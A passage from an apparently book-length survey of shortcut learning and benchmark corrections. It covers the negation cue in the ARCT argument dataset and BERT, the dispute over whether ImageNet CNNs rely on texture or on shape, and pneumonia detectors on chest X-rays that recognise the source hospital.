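To measure a cue, Niven and Kao defined three quantities. The applicability of a cue $k$, written $\alpha_k$, is the number of questions in which it appears in one warrant but not in the other. If "not" is in both warrants or neither, it cannot help anyone choose. Productivity is how often the cue points to the right answer when it applies, and coverage is how often it applies, out of all $n$ questions:

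$$\pi_k = \frac{\text{number of questions with } k \text{ in the correct warrant only}}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

With two possible answers, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. (A cue well below 50% would be just as useful to a model that learned to avoid it.) The two numbers together give the accuracy of a simple rule, which is to pick the warrant with the cue where the cue applies and guess otherwise:

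$$\text{accuracy} = \xi_k \pi_k + \frac{1 - \xi_k}{2}$$

"Not" was the strongest single-word cue they found. The last column below follows from the other two by this formula.

| Questions | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Development | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

Over the whole dataset, "not" applies to about 1,260 of the 1,970 questions and is right in about 770 of them, so a model can improve its accuracy on the training questions by relying on it. On the test questions, however, it barely helps. It applies to about 342 of the 444 and is right in about 178, seven more than guessing would get.

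So "not", the word that made this case well known, cannot by itself explain a score of 71% or 77%. Niven and Kao described it as one cue among many, including weaker single-word cues, such as "is", "do" and "are", and highly productive word pairs, such as "will not" and "cannot". BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, and Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned when to ignore the word and use something else, though they did not itemise what.

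### Was the score "entirely accounted for"?

Niven and Kao then ran partial-input baselines, similar to the hypothesis-only baseline for SNLI. They trained BERT on the warrants alone, then on the warrants with either the reason or the claim.

| What BERT read | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
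| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

The warrant-only result is damaging because the model had no argument to match the warrants to, yet its best run scored 71.2%, and even its median run beat every competition system except GIST.

Niven and Kao drew a stronger conclusion from the last column. Warrants alone gave 71%, and separately adding the reason and the claim raised that by four and two points. These figures total 77%, so they concluded that cues "entirely accounted for" BERT's score. This sum is doubtful because the two gains may come from the same questions, in which case they cannot be added. The gains are also small, since two points on this test set is nine questions, and each figure is the best of a set of runs whose scores varied widely. The same sum does not work with the medians, because adding the reason lowers the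 median by 10 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17. Many of those runs had probably failed to train, which is a fair reason to look at the best runs instead, but the differences between the best runs are still unreliable.

The SPR dataset showed that success on partial input does not always come from a spurious cue. A person who reads only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the two warrants about redirects can work out the answer without the reason. Even the warrants alone may help. Commenters usually assume things that are true, and other search engines do not redirect to Google, so a model with some knowledge of the world could do better than chance by picking the more believable warrant. Niven and Kao did not separate this possibility from reliance on cue words.

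### The mirrored test set

The competition's organisers had proposed a remedy that produced much better evidence. For every development and test question, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. In the copy of the Google question, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason is unchanged, and the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Most of the opposite claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

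Each pair of warrants now appears twice, with a different correct answer each time. A model that ignores the claim will pick the same warrant both times, whatever cues it uses, so it will be right once and wrong once and will always score 50%. The same is true of a model that picks the more believable sentence.

BERT's mean score on the mirrored questions was 50.4%, and its best was 53.3%. One can turn such scores into a rough estimate of how often the model used the claim properly. If it did so on a share $c$ of the questions, getting both copies right, and ignored the claim on the rest, then

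$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

The result is less than 1% for the average run and about 7% for the best run. This supports something close to Niven and Kao's strong conclusion without using the sum of best runs. Unlike the partial-input scores, it is also direct evidence about what BERT relied on.

The result does not support any claim about what BERT could have learned from other data. Niven and Kao issued a corrected version of the paper in September 2019 because the original had misdescribed the training set. Even the corrected version is inconsistent, since the text describes training on the original questions while a table caption still refers to "adversarial training and validation sets". The notes that Niven and Kao published with their code confirm that the text is correct. BERT trained on the original claims, plus a copy of each question with the two warrants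 in the opposite order. It saw no negated copies until it was tuned and tested.

In the original training questions, the claim is always the one the reason was chosen to support, so a model can do well without using the claim. Training on these questions therefore did little to teach BERT that changing the claim should change the answer. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on mirrored questions, it scored above chance on the mirrored test. They mention this only in a footnote, without giving the score, and attribute the result to cues that involve the claim and the warrants together.

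Such cues can survive mirroring. For example, a rule could pick the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant otherwise. It would answer both the original Google question and the mirrored copy correctly, because negating the claim and switching the answer cancel out. Feng and colleagues exploited the same gap with planted code words that gave away the label only in combination. Niven and Kao may therefore be right about the footnoted result, but they left the evidence for a later paper. Their statement that all models score at random on the new dataset is true only for models trained on the old one. In the 2017 preprint, Habernal and colleagues had also tried training on opposite claims, and their simpler networks learned nothing from it.

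According to the code notes, the experiments also had a bug in how they set their random starting points, so nobody could reproduce the exact figures. Niven and Kao fixed the bug and reran everything. BERT's best run then scored 77.5% on the original test set and 53.9% on the mirrored one, so the bug had made no real difference.

The correction lag for BERT's 77% was zero. For the dataset, the lag was about ten months, from August 2017 to the June 2018 competition report, if the organisers' interpretation of the easiest and hardest questions counts as demonstrating the artifact. If only a controlled test counts, the lag was just under two years.

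### Old failures and new models

By November 2019, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, had already included both the original and mirrored versions of ARCT in a collection of common-sense tests. Without training the models on any of the questions, they joined each warrant with the reason and claim to form a passage, measured the probability each model assigned to the passage's words, and counted the more probable passage as the model's choice.

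This removes the main problem with the earlier experiments, since a model that has never trained on ARCT cannot have learned its cues there. On the original questions, five of the nine models scored slightly below 50%. BERT-large, the size Niven and Kao had used, got 47.7%. That fits the old suspicion that the edited, correct warrants read a little less naturally, and counts somewhat against the idea that they are more believable, at least by BERT's scoring. On the mirrored questions, where any such bias cancels out, all nine models scored above 50%. BERT-large got 51.7%, and RoBERTa-large, a similar model trained on much more text, got 59.9%. By the formula above, RoBERTa-large used the claim properly on about a fifth of the questions. Zhou and colleagues list a human score of 90.9% for both versions, but that figure is from people with extensive training who answered the original questions.

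Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension", but RoBERTa came out in the same month as their paper, so their finding soon described an older model. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021), SNLI's lead author, accepts their result as one of several that exposed real overconfidence. But he argues that researchers often cite an old model's failure as if it applied to new ones. This is a common form of what he calls underclaiming, which is making language models out to be less capable than they are.

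His main example is a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers questions about it. They added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. People were rarely fooled, but models often took their answer from the new sentence. The best system they tested fell from 81 to 39 on a 100-point scale that measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

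That system predated BERT and, like the early SNLI models, lacked BERT's training on general text. A small version of BERT scored 87 on the ordinary questions and 64 on the altered ones. XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 89 and 69. The error on the altered questions had fallen from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet Bowman found prominent papers from 2020 that still cited Jia and Liang as evidence about current systems.

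Bowman also looked at how old the models in critical papers were. In a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. In a similar check of a conference later that year, the gap was two years. This gap differs from the correction lag, which is measured from a result, not from a model's release. Someone who reads the literature at any one time will therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman notes that this imbalance tends to persist because developers routinely check that a new model repeats the old one's successes but have less reason to check whether it repeats the failures.

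He thinks this does practical harm. If researchers tell a company that its system does not understand language, but the company can see that it works well enough for its purposes, the company will be less inclined to listen when they warn about bias. Underestimating current models also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether better models exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. Niven and Kao do well by this standard. They named the model, which was among the best available, and the mirrored set follows a fixed rule that the organisers had proposed before BERT existed.

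Even so, Bowman arguably goes too far in places. He writes that there is no reason to expect the failures of current systems to resemble those of 2017, in degree or in kind. Yet in his own figures, one irrelevant sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, which suggests that the same kind of failure persisted until at least 2019. His estimate of the lag is based on ten papers. A finding about a dataset also remains relevant when newer models replace the ones tested. ARCT's correct warrants contain too many negations whichever model is used, so a high score from a new model on the original questions still needs checking.

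Niven and Kao asked that their mirrored set become the standard for this task, but seven years later it has not. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into a large benchmark of argument skills. For choosing warrants, it lists the original competition data and does not cite Niven and Kao. Henning Wachsmuth co-wrote both *ArgBench* and the 2018 report that first proposed the mirrored test.

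On those original questions, Llama 3.3, an openly available model from December 2024, scored 0.865 with instructions alone and 0.908 when the prompt also included four solved examples. The measure, macro F1, is close to plain accuracy here, so the second score is about level with people trained in logic. The negation artifact probably doesn't explain much of this, because the model was given no training set from which to learn the pattern, and "not" barely helps predict the answers to the test questions. But the questions and answers have been public since 2018 and may have been in the model's training data. Mirrored questions, preferably with newly written claims, would help show whether the model follows the argument or has memorized the answer.

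*ArgBench* also illustrates Bowman's problem. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step, Llama's score on the warrants fell to 0.549, and that of another model, Qwen3-32b, fell from 0.876 to 0.673. Ajjour and colleagues take the poor results on reasoning tasks as a sign that step-by-step methods are inadequate for them. But in 78% of the reasoning questions, Qwen3-32b ran out of space before giving an answer, and the researchers filled in a random one. Llama often ignored the required answer format. At least part of the drop therefore reflects how the test collected answers rather than how well the models reasoned.

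## ImageNet classifiers: shape, texture and a disputed correction

Convolutional neural networks classified photographs as accurately as their developers reported, but researchers had to revise their account of how the networks did it. Many had assumed that the networks recognised objects by shape. In 2018 a group in Tübingen reported that the networks relied mainly on texture, and in 2025 a group based mostly in Berlin disputed that finding.

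### The belief in shape

ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and other groups soon adopted the design. A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. The first layer applies many small filters at every position, for instance to detect edges. Each later layer combines the outputs of the one before, so its units respond to larger areas of the image.

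Scores rose quickly. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that AlexNet's first guess was right for 56.4% of photographs, compared with 76.6% for ResNet-50, a 2015 design that became a standard research model.

Researchers naturally supposed that such layers would assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis and collected statements of it. In a 2015 review, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described middle layers that recognise parts of familiar objects and later layers that detect objects as combinations of those parts. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that year that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with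 each category".

Some experiments seemed to support the shape hypothesis. Kubilius and colleagues concluded in 2016 that networks learn representations of shape resembling those of people, and Ritter and colleagues found in 2017 that networks favour shape over colour, as children do. But the second study compared shape only with colour, not with texture. Other findings fitted the hypothesis badly. Networks could still classify images after researchers had destroyed their overall shape, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but leave out its surface.

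### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by showing networks and people black silhouettes and line drawings of objects. The networks did much worse than the people. This was weak evidence that networks rely on texture, since a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings because they look unfamiliar, whatever features it normally uses.

They therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images that still resembled photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 close-ups, in 16 everyday categories. For objects with no typical surface, such as bottles, the "texture" was a picture filled with them. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks in the study had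 classified correctly. They generated 1,280 combinations, including a cat with the skin of an elephant, and excluded the few with matching shape and texture from the analysis.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right answer. The score counts only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

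$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1%, so it named the texture in the other 77.9% of the answers that counted. The shape bias was 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

The study included 48,560 trials by 97 people in nine experiments, but most were simpler tests and controls. The main comparison uses 12,800 trials by ten people. In one control, ten other people were told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, and they still showed a substantial shape bias.

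The shape bias formula leaves out answers that matched neither cue. When Hermann and colleagues repeated the test, ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. For the remaining 40% of the images, the network named something else. Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

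The researchers also made images without style transfer, to check that it had not caused the result. They cut the shape of an object out of a sheet of texture and left the background white. Networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret and reported the results in an appendix.

### What small patches can do

If texture is enough to do well on ImageNet, training puts little pressure on a network to learn anything else. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) tested how well a network can classify images from local information alone. Brendel and Bethge, who also co-wrote the texture study, altered ResNet-50 to examine small patches separately and pool the evidence, ignoring each patch's position. They called the result a BagNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from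 images 224 pixels wide, its top five predictions included the right category for 87.6% of the photographs. With patches half as wide, it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

A BagNet works much like a partial-input baseline, so its high score does not show that an ordinary network relies on patches alone. The score also does not distinguish between using texture and using the shape of small parts, since a 33-pixel patch may contain an eye or a beak rather than fur.

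Geirhos and colleagues then built a training set in which local surface patterns were useless. For Stylized-ImageNet they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly kept the outlines and replaced the surfaces. BagNets, which can use only local information, did badly on it. The table gives the share of images for which the right category was among the five best guesses. (The ImageNet figure for the largest patches is slightly below the one that Brendel and Bethge report.)

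| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias to the ImageNet photographs and suggested that ordinary networks might be taking a shortcut by relying on texture.

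The term "shortcut" fits texture less well than it fits the word "nobody" in SNLI. Elephants have elephant skin wherever someone photographs them, so their texture is not an accident of how ImageNet's makers gathered the pictures. A network that uses it is still recognising elephants in the ordinary sense. The result undermined the inference from a human-like score to a human-like method, which mattered especially to neuroscientists who used these networks as models of human vision.

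The paper's title also states that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but the paper's evidence for this is mixed. On a standard test with corrupted images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, and training on both versions of ImageNet reduced it to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylized images, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 77.3. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training images rather than a preference for shape, a possibility Mummadi and colleagues raised in 2021.

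### How training changes the preference

Hermann and colleagues asked whether the bias came from the convolutional design or from the data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images whose shape and texture indicated different answers, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of a different letter, which made both cues equally recoverable. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the convolutional design did not prevent them from using overall shape.

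How much a classifier relies on shape depends partly on data augmentation, the usual practice of altering training photographs at random. The most common alteration is to cut out a random piece of the photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A small piece of a dog photograph may show plenty of fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues took the piece from the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

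Distorting the colours, blurring the photographs and adding noise each raised shape bias further, and the effects added up. With strong versions of all three, larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so either the preference for texture or the settings that came with it had been helping accuracy. These alterations account for a large part of the bias, but even the most shape-biased network remained far from the human figure.

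A network also learns more about shape than its answers reflect. Hermann and colleagues could extract this additional information from its later layers. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, likewise found that networks encode shape, largely in their last few layers.

### Removing one cue at a time

For nearly seven years, researchers usually used the cue-conflict test to measure what image classifiers rely on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the test forces a network to choose between two conflicting cues. The network may follow the more conspicuous one, which does not show how much it needs either cue to recognise an ordinary photograph. The test also leaves out colour.

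They also found three faults in the 2018 experiment. The transferred textures included colours and fragments of outline. Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so an image contained much more of the texture than of the shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

The appendix to the 2018 paper supports the second objection, because the networks' texture bias weakened when the texture stayed inside the object. The bias did not disappear, though, so the background cannot fully explain it. Nobody has measured the effect of the icons. The control in which people had to name the textures does not settle that question, because they clicked on the same icons.

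Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy dropped. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. A ResNet-50 had classified most of these photographs with high confidence. They disturbed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape (the contours of smaller parts) by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely spares edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a written list of category names. Each person saw only one version of any photograph.

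The table shows the share of original accuracy kept by people and by seven of the twelve networks. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
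| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disturbing local shape hurt the performance of every network, and of people, by far the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have been mistaken for a texture bias in the 2018 experiment. The pattern held for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Categories that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, corn, guacamole and stone walls.

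Modern training raised what ResNet-50 kept under this treatment from 28% to 62%, level with the transformer ViT. CLIP came closest to people. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 were as fragile as the old ResNet-50 despite newer training methods.

The researchers also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite image datasets. Medical classifiers lost a lot of accuracy without colour, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Satellite classifiers relied much more on texture than the others, probably because farmland and housing look more like repeating patterns than objects with an outline. The same architecture favoured different cues in different fields, which is evidence against it having a fixed preference for one cue.

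Burgert and colleagues presented the paper in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 4 December 2025. Conference organisers gave such talks to the top 0.35% of submissions, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, a notice from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the researchers work.

A weakness of the paper's central comparison is that it may have disrupted shape more than texture. By the researchers' measure, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape in the photographs, while a typical setting of the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. The two scales are not directly comparable, but if the shape treatment was harsher, it would reduce accuracy more even in a network that relied on both cues equally.

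Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing them onto intact photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its original accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after real shuffling, so the lines could explain up to half of the loss. They explain little of the loss for ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling.

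A less discussed difference between the two studies is that Burgert and colleagues trained their basic ResNet-50 on crops covering at least 30% of each photograph, rather than the usual minimum of 8%. Given what Hermann and colleagues found about crops, this ResNet-50 may have been somewhat less biased towards texture than the one tested in 2018.

### Replies in 2026

The original authors do not appear to have replied directly. Two of them, Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, co-wrote Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, which restates the texture finding without citing the Berlin study. The paper does acknowledge a flaw in the shape-bias score. Because the score excludes wrong answers, a network can score well by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsense answers to the rest.

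The experiments in that paper also make the score look less like a fixed trait of a network. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images slightly, without changing the networks, the shape bias of one large CLIP-style model rose from 60% to 96%, the human level. With somewhat stronger blur, a standard ResNet-101 reached 80%, about the same as ResNet-50 had reached only after training on a new dataset.

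Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the 2018 images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people couldn't recognise many of the textures, part of the 95.9% may reflect that rather than a preference for shape.

Kim and colleagues also fault the Berlin study for not fully accounting for low-level texture, and propose a replacement for both tests. They show a network pure shapes and pure textures in separate images and record how high the right category ranks among its guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 by this measure, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But because no image in the new test contains two competing cues, it measures how well a network can use each cue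 alone, rather than which cue it follows when the two conflict. The researchers also chose categories in which one cue or the other was easy to recognise.

The most direct challenge to the Berlin result came in July 2026. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that two treatments are comparable only if they equally damage the information that distinguishes the categories. Moving a picture five pixels sideways, for instance, sharply lowers the shape measures that Burgert and colleagues used, although the object remains just as recognisable.

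To measure damage on one scale, they described each photograph by a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed a ratio $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before the images were altered. At equal SDI values, all five convolutional networks that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which weakens texture, than from a distortion that weakens shape. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture after all.

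The change of treatment may explain the reversal more than this calibration does. Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with a smooth warp, which bends an object but keeps its parts connected and in order. At a single typical setting, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more from the blur than from the warp. The blur also reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value, so it was not a clean treatment either. The researchers limit their conclusion to these treatments, networks and features.

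The strongest claim comes from a position paper at ICML, another leading conference. In the slides for it, Kayyam (2026), *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes the texture bias to the convolutional design and expects that more data will not fix it. Kayyam trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either shape or texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the swapped-texture and single-cue tests agreed on these images.

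That explanation does not fit well with the rest of the evidence. In Kayyam's experiment, a simple network without convolutions also did better with texture alone. The earlier studies greatly changed ResNet-50's behaviour by changing only how they trained it. Convolutional design may well make texture easier to learn in some settings, but it does not determine the outcome.

### Where the two experiments agree and conflict

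The 2018 test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, while the 2025 test measures how much its accuracy depends on each cue. A network could follow texture in a composite image and still need contours to recognise an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues ran no conflict test of their own, so their title claims more than their experiment can show. Networks could still be "biased towards texture" in the original sense.

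The results also overlap more than the titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with *global* shape, and the Berlin figures mostly support them on that contrast. Eleven of the twelve networks lost more accuracy from smoothing texture than from shuffling a 3-by-3 grid, while people lost more from the shuffling. The pieces of such a grid are large, so much of an object's shape survives. Both groups therefore describe networks that depend heavily on small-scale information, and they disagree partly over what to call it. Under the 2018 definition, a crowd of bottles counts as a texture, but the Berlin group would call each bottle's contour local shape. Kayyam's *Position* makes a similar point about local fragments being mistaken for an understanding of shape.

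Researchers still disagree about whether small contours matter more than surface patterns in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues hold that they do, Jiang and colleagues hold the reverse, and the results so far depend on how the images are damaged. The two original studies also point to different conclusions about people. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people and networks use fundamentally different strategies, but in the Berlin data the same treatment impairs both people and networks most, and people are simply much more robust to it.

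Global shape, at least, can be tested more cleanly, without forcing a choice between shape and texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images made from exactly the same patches, arranged to form two different objects. The objects differ only in how the patches are arranged, and a network gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly.

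The correction lag is hard to measure for an interpretation. Geirhos and colleagues posted their paper on 29 November 2018, about six years after AlexNet's victory and three years after the clearest statements of the shape hypothesis. The Berlin challenge came six years and ten months later, and Jiang and colleagues replied within another ten months.

Many researchers still treat the 2018 result as settled. Nam, Rios and Mel (2026), in *ShapeY*, write that deep networks often rely on texture and background, and Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, describe neural networks in general as more biased towards texture. Such statements overlook how much newer systems differ, as do the citations of language models' old failures that Bowman complained about. Wolff and colleagues list a 22-billion-parameter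 transformer with a shape bias of 87% on the original test.

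## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: recognising the hospital

A network trained on medical images can pick up marks that are not part of the patient's body, such as the metal token technicians use to mark left and right on an X-ray. In 2018, researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed that networks trained to detect pneumonia could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and that this could raise their scores without making them better at finding the disease. The researchers started from CheXNet, a celebrated pneumonia detector from Stanford University, but their results are stronger evidence against carelessly pooling data from different hospitals than against CheXNet itself.

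### CheXNet and the radiologists

On 26 September 2017, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had assigned each image up to 14 labels, such as pneumonia, mass or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), based on radiologists' reports. Nobody had checked the labels image by image. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner inspected a sample by eye. The dataset's positive labels were mostly 10% to 30% less reliable than its documentation stated, according to AuntMinnie's *Study: Public image datasets may have QC issues*.

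A Stanford group led by Andrew Ng used these images to build a pneumonia detector in about a month. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that the detector found pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The detector, also called CheXNet, is a 121-layer convolutional network that takes an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability of pneumonia.

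For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience independently labelled 420 of the NIH images. The researchers compared each radiologist with the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet with the majority vote of each possible group of three. CheXNet's AUC was 0.788. With a suitable cut-off for turning its output into a yes or no, CheXNet both missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than the average radiologist.

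"Better than radiologists" therefore meant closer to the majority opinion of other radiologists looking at the same image. Neither the model nor the radiologists saw the patient's history, earlier scans or a side view, and Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that this probably understated what radiologists can do. All the training and test images came from the NIH.

The publicity left out most of this. Ng asked on Twitter, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" (reproduced in BigDATAwire's *AI Excels at Detecting Pneumonia in X-Rays*, 2017). Rajpurkar told The Stanford Daily, "We no longer need to rely on experts" (*Stanford researchers' algorithm diagnoses pneumonia better than doctors*, 2017). Radiologists objected under Ng's post that an X-ray is only one part of diagnosing pneumonia, according to Practical Patient Care.

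The group later made a more modest claim. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, November 2018) compared a successor, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists. CheXNeXt's AUC for pneumonia was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823, which was not a statistically significant difference. Across all 14 conditions, CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on one, worse on three and about the same on ten. The researchers listed the use of data from a single institution as a main limitation.

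### Three hospital systems

By then, researchers at Mount Sinai had tested similar networks on X-rays from elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 frontal X-rays: the 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. The researchers had posted a preprint that July as *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*.

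Zech and colleagues describe their work as reproducing CheXNet, but they trained their own networks with the same 121-layer design instead of testing Stanford's trained network. Their training images came from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test data, and they used the Indiana images only for testing. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia.

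| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The study made five comparisons between a network's score at the hospitals it was trained on and its score at a new one. In three of them, the score at the new hospital was significantly lower. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at the NIH, and the network trained on both did worse at Indiana. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks showed no clear drop at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

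Besides shortcuts, differences in labelling and patients could also have contributed to the drops. Software labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines, which technicians wheel to people too ill to leave their beds, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients.

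The bottom row of the table shows that the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH ones. At each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. Nearly all of its apparent advantage on the pooled images came from comparing patients of one hospital with patients of the other.

### Tokens, corners and scanners

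A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network solely for that task, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

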